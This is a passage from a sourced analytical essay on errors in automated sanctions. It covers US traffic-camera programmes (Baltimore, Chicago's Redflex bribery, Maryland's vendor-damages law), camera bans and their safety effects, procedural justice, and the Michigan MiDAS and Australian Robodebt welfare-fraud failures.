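The inspector general also examined the police approval that was supposed to catch the vendors' mistakes. Vendors sent about 2,500 tickets a day, and two officers each spent about three hours reviewing them, or about nine seconds per ticket. The police department's own figure implied 24 seconds.

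The police refused the investigators' requests for interviews, Brekford did not cooperate at all, and three city departments gave three different figures for the programme's revenue, ranging from $65 million to $114 million. The article says that the vendors knew about the false readings and sent the tickets anyway, expecting people to pay rather than go to court. The passages it quotes from the inspector general show only that the vendors had a motive to be careless. They do not show that this motive caused any particular wrong ticket, since radar can misread a flat-backed truck however the city pays the vendor.

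The inspector general also concluded that Alexander Sanchez, then the mayor's chief of staff, had tried to steer a camera contract to Xerox. He had spoken with a Xerox lobbyist up to ten times a month. The inquiry did not establish whether he received anything of value. He had resigned in May.

### Making the vendor pay for mistakes

According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Baltimore City* (2014), a bill in the 2014 session would have required whoever maintained a speed camera in Baltimore to pay the driver $125 whenever a court found that a ticket from the camera was wrong.

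Paying the driver would have raised both the vendor's charge for errors and the chance of finding them. The wrongly fined Baltimore driver with a 90 percent chance of winning would otherwise do better to pay the $40 fine than spend four hours contesting it. A $125 payment would raise that driver's average gain from contesting to $148.50. The legislature's analysts expected more trials, potentially many more. But if few drivers had responded, the charge would have been too small to deter errors. For a vendor earning $20 from a ticket that is as likely to be wrong as right, $125 is a deterrent only if someone finds at least 32 percent of errors.

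The Maryland General Assembly instead passed a broader law, the *Speed Monitoring Systems Reform Act of 2014*. The current text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 21-809*, forbids paying a contractor per ticket if it operates the cameras "in any manner" or processes the tickets. It also requires every contract to include damages if more than 5 percent of the cases a contractor submits in a calendar year are "erroneous violations". The contractor then owes at least half the fine for each erroneous violation, plus any refunds the authority has paid.

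Erroneous violations include those with a mismatched plate, a car standing still in the pictures, a wrong speed, or a camera whose calibration certificate has expired. The damages apply to cases submitted for review, so a vendor can owe money for a mistake that the police caught before anyone was fined.

When a driver has paid a $40 fine for a wrong ticket, the vendor is charged at least $60, which covers $20 in damages and the $40 refund. That would not deter a vendor that earns $20 a ticket from issuing one with an even chance of being wrong, unless someone found two-thirds of errors. If the vendor earns nothing from an extra ticket, any charge deters it. The ban on per-ticket fees therefore matters more than the damages.

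The 5 percent threshold weakens the damages further. A vendor that submits 100,000 cases in a year owes nothing if 5,000 are errors, but at least $100,020 plus refunds if 5,001 are. A vendor near the threshold therefore has a strong reason to be careful or to dispute the count, while one with a 2 percent error rate pays nothing. A programme-wide average can also hide a few bad cameras. Xerox put the error rate of Baltimore's five faulty cameras at 5.2 percent, but by its own figures the rate for the whole programme would have been far below the threshold.

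There appears to be no public record of any Maryland authority collecting these damages. The commission's annual report lists each programme's tickets, errors, revenue and payments to its vendor, but not damages. In the year to June 2025, the city of Frederick reported 1,097 errors and 18,632 tickets. The errors equal 5.9 percent of the tickets, or 5.6 percent of tickets and errors combined. The law uses calendar years and counts every case submitted, so Frederick may not have crossed the threshold. If it did, the damages would have been at least about $22,000 before refunds, or about 2.4 percent of the $898,498 the city paid its vendor.

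Baltimore reported no errors in 577,069 tickets, which is hard to believe. The Maryland Office of Program Evaluation and Government Accountability's *Evaluation of Speed Monitoring Systems* (2026) found that just under 4 percent of recorded violations in several large programmes were dismissed. Some were dismissed because of equipment errors, but others because they involved emergency vehicles. Baltimore may still not be tracking errors as the law defines them, a failing its auditor criticised in 2018.

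The law also requires each authority to appoint someone who does not work for the vendor to review any ticket if the vehicle's owner asks in time, and to void it if it is erroneous. The reviewer may not class a ticket as erroneous solely because a court dismissed it. This is reasonable, since courts dismiss tickets for many reasons, but it means a driver who wins in court does not necessarily add to the count of errors that triggers damages.

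Officials also need data that the vendors usually hold. When Mount Rainier changed vendors, the old one refused to hand over the records for each camera. Montgomery County could not report at all because of a contract dispute. An authority is most likely to want damages when it has fallen out with its vendor, which is also when the vendor is least likely to supply the evidence.

### Chicago's flat fees and the Redflex bribes

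Chicago is a good test of whether a flat fee prevents these problems. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014), Redflex ran the city's red-light cameras from 2003 to 2013 for $3,250 to $5,000 a month per camera system. Xerox took over fully in February 2014, also at a flat rate, so neither company earned more from an extra ticket.

But Redflex did earn more from extra cameras, and it bribed an official to get them. John Bills, an assistant transportation commissioner, ran the camera programme and sat on the committee that recommended Redflex. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, in *Former Redflex CEO Pleads Guilty To Corruption*, describes how the company hired his friend Martin O'Malley as a contractor whose pay rose as the city added cameras. O'Malley gave Bills envelopes of cash and bought a condo in Arizona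 that Bills used as his own. Redflex also paid for Bills's golf trips, flights and hotels. In February 2008 the city awarded the company two contracts worth about $99 million, one of them without competition.

Redflex's former chief executive, Karen Finley, received 30 months in prison in November 2016, according to *Former Redflex CEO Sentenced To 30 Months For Corruption*, from the same prosecutors. O'Malley received six months and Bills ten years.

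Chicago had paid Redflex $126 million over the decade. It sued the company for $300 million and settled for $20 million, according to Cherone's *City To Get $20M From Red-Light Camera Firm That Bribed Official* (2017). The Chicago Mayor's Press Office, in *Mayor Emanuel Announces $20 Million Settlement Between City Of Chicago And Redflex* (2017), set out instalments running to 2023 and quoted the city's chief lawyer on the company's "serious financial challenges". Reason's *Chicago to Give Back Millions in Traffic Camera Fines* reports that the city planned to put $10 million of this towards its settlement with drivers who had not received a required second notice.

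### Errors that a flat fee did not prevent

In the spring of 2011, the camera at 119th and Halsted began recording vehicles moving as slowly as 5 miles per hour, although Redflex's cameras were supposed to ignore those moving at less than 15. Over seven weeks it produced 1,618 tickets that the normal setting would have prevented. A Redflex technician inspected the camera during that period and noted no problem with the setting. These drivers may well have broken the law, but the city would not have ticketed them at any other junction.

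The opposite happened at Kimball, Lincoln and McCormick, where the sensor in the right-turn lane hardly worked for four and a half years. The inspector general estimated that the city missed as many as 45,444 violations, worth more than $4.5 million. Redflex's technicians apparently knew of the fault, because they skipped that lane in their monthly tests. Redflex's fee did not depend on the number of tickets, whereas a vendor paid per ticket would have had a strong reason to repair the sensor.

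The city noticed neither problem. Redflex's contracts required daily checks for anomalies, but the transport department never asked to see the results. Each month its staff looked only at the ten cameras with the most tickets and the ten with the fewest, and concentrated on those with the fewest. They told the inspector general that they saw their job as keeping the cameras running rather than checking their accuracy. This may be partly because the official who should have been questioning Redflex was taking its money until 2011, but supervision did not improve after he retired.

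The *Chicago Tribune* found the spikes years later. By then, Xerox had erased the roadside computers' hard drives to reuse them, which destroyed any maintenance records Redflex had stored there. The transport department could explain only 3 of the 12 spikes. It has since built an early warning system with Xerox that flags a camera when its count differs sharply from its average over the previous 60 days.

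### The 2.9-second yellow lights

Under federal guidance, a yellow light should last at least three seconds. While Redflex ran the cameras, the city had it reject any case with a shorter recorded yellow. After Xerox took over, the city told it to accept cases with yellows of 2.9 seconds, without any public announcement. The city reasoned that an industry standard lets signal timers vary by a tenth of a second.

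Chicago lowered the minimum yellow-light time at which it would accept a ticket. About 77,000 tickets followed, worth $7.7 million in fines, according to Streetsblog Chicago's *Inspector General Issues a Reality Check on Trib's Red Light Cam Spin* (2014). The inspector general found no evidence that the city had shortened yellow lights to catch more drivers, although an ABA Journal headline attributed the tickets to shorter yellows.

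Many of the 77,000 drivers would probably have run the light anyway. Xerox's equipment cut off the later decimal places, so a yellow recorded as 2.9 seconds might have lasted 2.99. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about four feet in a tenth of a second, so the lost time could affect only drivers who crossed the line just as the light turned red. Still, the same driver at the same light would not have received a ticket a year earlier. WBEZ's *Are Chicago's shorter yellow lights unsafe, or just unfair?* reports that some traffic engineers thought even three seconds was too short.

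In DNAinfo's *IG Report Slams Red Light Camera Program for Poor Management* (2014), an alderman asked whether the change was "a money decision or a safety decision". Streetsblog Chicago rejected the *Tribune*'s view that the change was cynical. The city's motive remains unclear, but Xerox had nothing to gain because its fee was the same either way.

| Harm in Chicago | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Redflex won and expanded its contracts through bribes | Corruption |
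| 1,618 extra tickets at 119th and Halsted | A wrong setting that neither Redflex nor the city corrected for seven weeks |
| 77,000 tickets after yellows recorded as under three seconds | The city's instruction to Xerox |
| Tickets without a second notice, and early late fees | The city's own procedures |

Per-ticket pay caused none of these harms, but the city still earned money from every ticket. If a $100 ticket is as likely to be wrong as right and drivers find 1 in every 100 errors, the city can expect to refund an average of 50 cents and keep $99.50 from each driver who pays. Paying the vendor a flat fee removes its reason to issue doubtful tickets, but the city still has a reason to issue them.

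### Does the city's approval protect drivers?

Vendors usually argue that the authority, not the company, decides whether to issue each ticket. In Baltimore that decision took nine seconds. Chicago had a stronger check, because a separate contractor, IBM, reviewed every case the camera vendor accepted and retyped the number plate. Chicago's contracts also required at least 85 percent of Redflex's cases and 90 percent of Xerox's to be good enough to support a ticket.

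Even a small charge for errors is effective if an independent reviewer checks every case, because the reviewer will find most of the obvious errors. But the city never charged Redflex. It charged Xerox $28,867 for missed performance targets in the first year of its contract, about 0.3 percent of the average annual value of the $44 million deal. IBM's reviewers followed the rules that the city and the vendor had agreed on, so they would have approved a case in which the yellow light lasted 2.9 seconds.

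Some hearing officers objected and dismissed tickets issued after short yellow lights. The city's lawyers then tried to arrange training for them on yellow light times. The transport department suspended the practice in September 2014, two months after the *Tribune*'s report, and later restored the three-second minimum. The transport and finance departments both met the hearings department every week, but neither had used hearing results to look for problems with the cameras.

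Some contracts also make it expensive for a city to waive tickets. Madsen and Baxandall found that Walnut, California, risked a financial penalty if it waived more than 10 percent of the violations that Redflex's cameras identified. Baytown, Texas, began waiving many tickets after voters required a police officer to be present at the junction. Its vendor, American Traffic Solutions, sued, arguing that the contract obliged the city to issue the tickets. In August 2011, Baytown agreed to pay $1 million to have the cameras removed early.

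## Why do people turn against camera programmes, and what is lost when they end?

Many American towns have switched off their cameras, as Baytown did. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, reports in *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* that 343 American communities still use red-light cameras, and that the number has fallen by more than a third since 2012. IIHS says towns often give local opposition as a reason for ending their programmes. Studies can measure what happens to driving after the cameras go, but it is much harder to establish which complaint led to their removal.

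### Votes, bans and a compromise

Houston's voters ended the city's red-light camera programme in a 2010 referendum. Montana banned red-light cameras statewide in 2009, and Texas did the same in 2019.

The Canadian province of Ontario did the same for speed cameras. In September 2025 its premier, Doug Ford, announced a ban on city-run cameras, calling them a "cash grab". He also objected that tickets reached drivers weeks after the event (CP24, 2025). The Government of Ontario's news release, *Ontario Protecting Taxpayers by Banning Municipal Speed Cameras* (2025), also stressed revenue and the cost of living. The ban took effect on 14 November 2025. Tickets issued before then remained valid, so the ban prevented future wrong fines but did not correct earlier ones.

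Some cities had been looking for milder remedies than ending their camera programmes. In June 2025 Toronto's council asked its staff whether the city could limit the number of tickets an owner received from one camera before the first notice arrived (City of Toronto, 2025). In Western Australia, seatbelt fines had also built up before the first notice arrived. The City of Brampton urged Ontario to keep cameras near schools, with tighter standards and oversight and fairer fees. The province instead offered cities C$210 million for speed bumps, roundabouts and flashing signs.

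Georgia came close to banning school-zone speed cameras, then chose a compromise. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia lawmakers fail to pass school zone speed camera reforms* reports that the station found three cities where drivers received tickets while the cameras and the school-zone warning lights were out of sync. More than 100 legislators signed a bill to ban the cameras. The state House passed that bill and a milder one in 2025, but the Senate passed neither. The Georgia Virtue's *A Far Cry from Prohibition* (2026) notes that camera companies had donated to the campaigns of several powerful senators, though this does not establish why the bills failed.

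The Senate revived one of the bills in 2026 with new limits. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that these answered complaints about towns enforcing school-zone limits outside school hours and during holidays. The governor signed the result on 12 May, according to BillSponsor's *Georgia House Bill 651*. The text, Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 651* (2026), has a provision for most of the common complaints:

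| Complaint | What the Georgia law does |
|---|---|
| Fines outside school hours | Limits enforcement to school days, from an hour before classes to an hour after |
| Unclear warnings | Requires signs that flash while the camera can issue fines, from July 2027 |
| Fines that grow | Bans late fees and caps the processing fee at $10, down from $25 |
| Towns doing it for the money | Presumes an improper motive if speeding fines reach 35 percent of a police budget, unless the police can rebut it |
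| Officials ignoring the rules | Allows the state to fine them $2,500, then $5,000, and then suspend the town's permit |
| Nobody asked the voters | Requires a referendum before any new or renewed contract, from July 2027 |

A yes vote authorises cameras for six years, and a no vote rules out another referendum for three. Macon-Bibb County, which collected $4.2 million from its cameras in 2024, may be among the first to vote. The Macon Melody's *New legislation leaves fate of school zone cameras unclear* reports that the county's camera contract renews automatically every July unless one side objects. Lawyers may argue about whether an automatic renewal requires a vote.

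The law lets the state investigate complaints about how a town uses its cameras, but it does not require random audits or a review of past citations. According to WSB-TV's *Georgia police report misfunctioning speed cameras near elementary school* (2026), within six weeks after the law's first provisions took effect, police in Jackson, Georgia, suspended a camera near an elementary school because it was applying the wrong speed limit. They promised to put things right for drivers who had been cited. Restricting the camera's hours would not have prevented the mistake.

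Florida's disputes have also been mostly about signs and legal authority, such as a "when flashing" sign in Hillsborough County that had no light, and cameras that the state had not approved.

### Which complaint moves voters?

People who oppose cameras may have been wrongly fined, or may think the rules or signs unfair. They may believe the city only wants the money, dislike being photographed, or simply resent being caught. Each complaint needs a different response. A city can refund a wrong fine, move a sign, give up the revenue, or keep fewer pictures for less time. It can satisfy drivers who resent being caught only by catching fewer people.

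Wrongly fined drivers are too few to win a referendum by themselves. Even if 5 percent of fines were wrong, the other 95 percent would have gone to drivers who broke the rule. Errors can still matter politically, because a news story about a ticket for a stationary car reaches people who have never been fined. Drivers who were rightly fined may also prefer talking about that story, or about the revenue from fines, to admitting that they were speeding.

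In Ontario polls, support for cameras depended heavily on the question asked. AutoTrader (2025) reported that 73 percent of 1,500 drivers in the south of the province supported cameras in places such as school zones, in a survey commissioned by the Canadian Automobile Association, a motorists' group. In October, after Ford's announcement, Liaison Strategies polled 800 people. Valentin (2025), in *Ontario*, reports that 49 percent disapproved of the ban and 34 percent approved. Angus Reid Institute's *Need for speed?* (2025) describes a survey of 853 people soon after the ban began, in which 49 percent called it the wrong move and 38 percent the right one.

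So the ban went ahead without majority support in either poll. Angus Reid found that 60 percent of Premier Ford's own voters thought it was right, compared with 23 percent of those who voted for the left-wing New Democrats. The poll was taken after Ford had campaigned against the cameras for months, so it does not show whether his voters adopted his view of the cameras or he adopted theirs.

Liaison also asked people whether they agreed with the mayors and police, who said that cameras improved safety, or with Ford, who called them a cash grab. Respondents sided with the mayors and police by 54 to 36 percent. Neither option covered objections to being photographed or to badly placed signs. The published results of these two polls do not separate people who had been fined from people who had not, which makes it hard to tell whether resentment at being caught affected the answers.

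Nearly two-thirds of Liaison's respondents, including 41 percent of Ford's voters, said they would support cameras limited to school zones. Valentin called this a clear middle ground. The province already allowed cameras only in school zones and designated community safety zones, and more than 90 percent of Toronto's original sites were next to schools. Some people who wanted this compromise may not have known that the existing programme was close to it.

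The polls therefore cannot separate the five complaints. Politicians talk most about revenue, but that does not prove it matters most to voters. A pollster could test this by describing an imaginary programme to people and randomly varying one feature. Some people would read that the fines paid for road repairs, others that the police deleted the pictures after a month, and others that an auditor had found 1 wrong fine in 100. Differences in support between the groups would be due to the feature each had read about.

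The complaint about revenue has some substance, even where cities spend the money on safety. Toronto used its camera fines to pay for crossing guards, which cost C$31.2 million, and 18 traffic officers. When the programme ended, Mayor Olivia Chow warned that up to 1,000 jobs could be lost, according to the Angus Reid Institute. Ottawa lost about C$15 million a year and halved its 2026 road safety building programme, according to Global News. Supporters can say that speeding drivers were paying to protect children, but critics can reply that a city that pays its crossing guards with fines has a budget problem when drivers slow down.

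### Do cameras prevent crashes?

*Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (2010) is the standard review of speed cameras, published by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles systematic reviews of research. It covers 35 studies that compared places with and without cameras or tracked the same places over time. Near camera sites, crashes fell by 8 to 49 percent, and fatal and serious crashes by 11 to 44 percent. The reviewers thought the studies differed too much to justify a single average. They concluded that cameras reduce crashes but could not determine by how much.

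The quality of these studies was moderate at best, according to Cochrane's plain-language summary. One common problem is regression to the mean. Suppose a junction averages ten crashes a year, and the city installs a camera there after a year with sixteen. The next year's total will probably be closer to ten even if the camera does nothing, and a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the camera with a fall of about 38 percent. The results consistently point in the same direction, which is some reassurance, but a bias that affects many of the studies would also push their results in one direction.

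Red-light cameras have a more complicated effect, because a driver who brakes hard to avoid a fine may be hit from behind. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* (Cohn, Kakar and colleagues, 2020) combined results from 38 studies. Cameras were associated with 24 percent fewer right-angle crashes, in which one car drives into the side of another, and 20 percent fewer crashes that caused injury, but 19 percent more rear-end crashes. The reviewers judged only five of the studies to have a low risk of bias. Studies that allowed for regression to the mean tended to find smaller falls in right-angle crashes that caused injury.

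*Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of earlier reviews, describes a less favourable review by Erke, in which right-angle crashes fell by only about 10 percent and rear-end crashes rose by 40 percent. The overview rated the quality of Erke's review as critically low.

Suppose a junction has 40 right-angle and 60 rear-end crashes over several years. Based on the percentages from Cohn and colleagues, a camera would prevent about 10 right-angle crashes and cause about 11 rear-end crashes, raising the total slightly. But if half of right-angle crashes injure someone and only a fifth of rear-end crashes do, the number of injury crashes would fall from 32 to about 29. Opponents and supporters could both make truthful claims about the camera, because it would lead to more crashes overall but fewer injury crashes. Cameras are poorly suited to junctions with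 few right-angle crashes to prevent.

Cities can also reduce red-light running without fines. IIHS cites a Philadelphia study in which a longer yellow light cut violations by 36 percent, and adding a camera cut the remainder by 96 percent. Out of 100 violations, the longer yellow would leave 64, and the camera would then leave about 3. The camera did more, but lengthening the yellow first spares drivers the kind of ticket that caused so much anger in Chicago.

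### What happened after the cameras went

Comparing a city before and after a vote avoids some of the problem with bad years, because voters remove all the cameras at once, whatever each junction's recent record. In *Criminal Deterrence when There Are Offsetting Risks*, Gallagher and Fisher (2020) made this comparison for Houston's referendum, using 12 years of police data on the location of accidents. They found that the cameras changed the mix of accidents, but found no evidence that the cameras reduced the total number of accidents or injuries.

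In an earlier version of the study, summarised by Case Western Reserve University, right-angle accidents and similar collisions rose by 26 percent after the cameras were removed. The cameras had therefore kept them about 21 percent lower, close to the figure from Cohn and colleagues. Other accidents had been 18 percent higher with the cameras in place. Gallagher told the American Economic Association that cities should rely less on cameras and more on redesigning junctions, for example as roundabouts.

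Streetsblog's *Crashes Doubled After Houston Banned Red Light Cameras* (2015) gives a very different account of the same city, based on police department figures. Changes in traffic or in how the police record accidents can affect raw counts like these. The economists' comparison is a better guide to what the cameras did, and it suggests a much smaller effect.

IIHS has studied deaths across many cities instead of all accidents in one. *Effects of turning on and off red light cameras on fatal crashes* (Hu and Cicchino, 2017) compared 57 large American cities that introduced cameras with 33 that never had them. It also compared 19 cities that switched their cameras off with 31 in the same regions that kept them. Cities with cameras had a 21 percent lower rate of fatal red-light-running crashes, according to IIHS's *Red light running*. Cities that switched them off had a 30 percent higher rate,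 according to IIHS's *Turning off red light cameras costs lives, new research shows* (2016), which reports on an earlier version of the study with 14 such cities instead of 19.

These results and Houston's can both be right. Fatal crashes caused by red-light running are a tiny part of all accidents, so cameras could prevent some deaths without visibly changing a city's total number of accidents. IIHS estimated that cameras in 79 cities had saved nearly 1,300 lives up to 2014, an average of about 16 per city over the life of the programmes. But cities that chose to switch their cameras off may have differed in other ways from those that kept them, and choosing comparison cities from the same region only partly deals with this.

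Speeding rose in Toronto after Ontario cancelled its speed cameras. The City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026) compares speeds at 104 former camera sites with those recorded while the cameras were running. The proportion of vehicles going at least 11 kilometres per hour over the limit rose from 2.0 to 8.1 percent. On streets with a limit of 30 kilometres per hour, the proportion going at least 16 over rose from 1.4 to 7.2 percent. *Speeding on this Toronto street up more than 500%* (Wilson, 2026) reports that on Parkside Drive, where vandals had repeatedly cut down the camera, the number of vehicles travelling at 60 or more had risen by over 500 percent by July 2026.

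Many Ottawa drivers went back to speeding soon after the city's cameras were removed. At the first camera sites, 16 percent of drivers kept to the limit before the cameras were installed, and 87 percent did after four years with them. The share fell to 62 percent a week after the cameras were removed and 41 percent after twelve weeks, which erased about two-thirds of the improvement. The figures for the years with cameras come from only six of the eight original sites, and the city had not finished installing the replacement signs the province had ordered.

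Neither city's figures include similar streets that never had cameras, so some of the change may have had other causes. Still, other causes such as weather would not easily explain a fourfold rise in serious speeding across 104 sites. The rise also fits an earlier study by Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, which found that the cameras had reduced the share of speeding vehicles by 45 percent.

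Fatal collisions are too rare to show yet whether ending Toronto's camera programme has made its roads more dangerous. The city had 25 in the six months from December 2025, compared with 25, 16, 21 and 17 in the same months of the previous four years. If the underlying average had stayed at about 20, chance alone would produce 25 or more about one year in seven. Only two of the 25 happened within 100 metres of a former camera. City staff said they would need more time to measure any effect.

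### Does being heard make a fine easier to accept?

Research on procedural justice suggests that people judge a decision by the process as well as the outcome. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler reported on interviews with Chicago residents, including many who had dealt with the police and courts. Those who thought the procedure was fair tended to keep a better opinion of the authorities, even when the decision went against them. Tyler stressed that people's sense of fairness depends on having a say, being treated neutrally and with respect, and believing that officials mean well.

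Interviews cannot rule out that people describe the courts as fair because they already trust them, so psychologists have also run experiments. In 1990 Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave students a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented afterwards could not change the target, but they still rated the process as fairer than those who had no say did. Those who commented beforehand rated it fairest.

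Trials on real roads have given mixed results. In Queensland, officers at randomly chosen roadside breath-testing operations followed a script that explained the purpose of the test and invited the driver's views. These drivers thought better of the police than drivers stopped in the usual way. When police in Scotland tried something similar, the drivers who received the new treatment were, if anything, less satisfied.

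A camera is neutral in that it applies the same threshold to every car. But it gives drivers no say before the fine arrives, and people who think the city wants the money will not believe that officials mean well. Karen Bowman, the Florida teacher who told others not to fight their fines, did get to argue her case, but the magistrate had to apply a law he disliked. One driver's reaction proves little, but it is a reason to doubt that a hearing helps much when the person running it cannot fix the problem.

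Better hearings also reach too few people to change a vote directly. Suppose a city has 500,000 voters and fines 100,000 of them in a year, and 3 percent of those fined contest. Only 3,000 people, 0.6 percent of voters, would get the improved hearing. To reach many more people, a city would have to make the notice fairer, for instance by printing the limit that applied and the evidence for it, or publicise how it deals with mistakes.

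Publicising corrections could raise or lower support for cameras. A refund shows thousands of people that the city corrects its mistakes, but also that it made one. England's transport minister worried about this when he delayed announcing the motorway fault. Chicago ordered its 2014 audit to restore motorists' confidence, but the auditors counted invalid tickets and did not ask motorists what they thought. The Ontario polls measured support for the cameras, but not whether a better appeal, a refund or a published audit would have changed it. None of this evidence shows that correcting errors makes cameras more popular.

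Before a referendum on its cameras, a Georgia county could help to answer the question by auditing its fines, mailing the results to a random half of a sample of voters, and then asking the whole sample whether they support the cameras. With about 1,600 people in each half, the survey would probably detect a difference of five percentage points. If the letter made no difference, the county would still owe refunds to the drivers it had wrongly fined, but it could not count on those refunds to persuade voters to keep the programme.

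## Do the lessons hold when the sanction is larger and there is no photograph?

Governments and companies also use software to accuse people of benefit fraud, reclaim welfare payments and close accounts. These sanctions can cost far more than a speeding fine, and the evidence is usually a record of someone's income or behaviour over months instead of a photograph of one moment. Most of the lessons from traffic cameras still apply, and some matter more. When a Michigan agency rechecked tens of thousands of fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed 70 percent of them.

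### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether claimants had committed fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it could find someone guilty and set the penalty without human involvement. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state fined innocent people tens of thousands of dollars, and that the state auditor wanted the unemployment agency to explain its accusations better. According to a court order quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), the state made some people pay, or took their tax refunds, before they had a chance to present evidence.

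Speeding depends on how fast the car was going, but fraud depends on intent, which wage records cannot show. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), most of the people the agency later cleared of fraud had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat.

In other cases the agency had the timing wrong. Suppose a woman earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining seven. Her employer's report of $6,000 for the quarter and her claim are both correct, but a program that checks for wages and benefits in the same quarter may still flag her for hiding earnings. Unlike a traffic camera's photograph, which records the time of the alleged offence, the quarterly total does not show which weeks she earned the money in.

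Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases, about 7 percent. That share is higher than the 3 percent of New York drivers who contest a camera fine, but low for people accused of fraud. The agency then reviewed the 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent | about 34,200 |
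| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent | about 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70 percent | about 44,100 |

The camera figures don't show how many uncontested sanctions were wrong, a gap that Michigan's review nearly closes. By the agency's own later judgement, between 65 and 72 percent of all the fraud findings were wrong, whatever happened in the 4,955 appeals. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges changed or reversed 41 percent of the agency's decisions of all kinds. An estimate of the share of wrong fraud findings based on that rate would have been much too low.

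Investigators seem to have helped, since the agency reversed the findings they handled at about half the rate of the others. Some of the difference may be due to the kind of case the computer sent them. But 44 percent is still a very high error rate for decisions a person had looked at, and investigators who start from a computer's accusation may defer to it, as camera reviewers can.

News reports, politicians and a lawsuit drew attention to the fault. In August 2015 the agency stopped letting its computer system make findings on its own, and only trained staff now make them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). A first review in 2016 cleared 20,965 of 22,427 cases, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false'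 unemployment claims* (2017). By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Compensation took much longer. A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Someone whom MiDAS accused in October 2013 would have waited more than ten years. The claimants' lawyers say in Pitt Law's *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* that more than 3,000 people will share the settlement. The agency had first estimated that the fault affected more than 40,000. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the judge praised the lawyers for fully compensating everyone they could represent under the limits that Michigan's Supreme Court had set.

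### Australia's averaged incomes

Australia's welfare department ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019. It compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. If the two differed, it wrote to ask them to check, confirm or update their income. If they did not supply details, it could spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the average.

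Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. His annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights he was on benefits. If his benefit should fall by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 a fortnight, the department would calculate a debt of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, although he owes nothing.

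Averaging gives the right answer for people with a steady income all year, but it can be wrong for people whose income varies. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme said "it did not take a genius" to see this, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. To disprove the debt, the man would need evidence of what he had earned in each fortnight, possibly years earlier.

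In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them. A photograph can show whether a camera fine was right even if the driver ignores it, but under Robodebt the department had only the average to go on if a person did not respond. In the scheme's last three financial years, the department used averaging to calculate between 52 and 66 percent of debts.

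The department said that about 80 percent of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20 percent an error rate. Neither figure measured how many debts were wrong, because an averaged debt counted towards the 80 percent whether or not the person owed it.

*Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. The government often used private debt collectors.

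### Warnings that changed nothing

Robodebt's appeals revealed the fault early. The Royal Commission found 431 cases in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal was not satisfied with a debt because of averaging, and 114 in which it accepted averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. That is only about one decision for every 800 people affected, but almost 80 percent of the decisions went against averaging. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled the method unlawful, and he did so four more times that year.

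The department neither appealed these rulings nor changed the scheme. The tribunal held first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions, but an appeal by the department would have made Carney's reasoning public. Counting appeals by reason could have exposed England's motorway fault sooner, but it would have done little here unless someone outside the department could see the count.

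The department had other warnings. The legal magazine LSJ reports that government lawyers advised in 2014 that this use of averaging was unlawful, and that the proposal to Cabinet did not disclose that advice. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns in early 2016. Officials withheld the 2014 advice from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation in 2017. When a recipient named Masterton took the government to court in February 2019, the department recalculated her debt within five days. The Commission found that the department then tried to avoid a ruling on averaging.

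The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, delivered an opinion on the scheme in September 2019. Officials took five weeks to tell the minister, who ordered an end to debts based on averaging in November. The Commission said the scheme's unfairness became apparent in early 2017. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) show about 220,000 reviews before then and nearly 929,000 afterwards, so about four in five reviews came after the department should have known the scheme was unfair.

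The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government stop recovering debts that people are disputing, publish the rules its software applies, and set up a body to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that the department look for tribunal rulings with wider implications. The government accepted all of its recommendations, at least in principle.

### Accounts closed by the million

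Online platforms close accounts far more often than governments issue fines. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) lists 43.7 million account terminations in the European Union in the first half of 2025, 92 percent of them automated. Many were presumably fake accounts whose makers would never appeal, so a low appeal rate would reveal little about how many real people wrongly lost an account.

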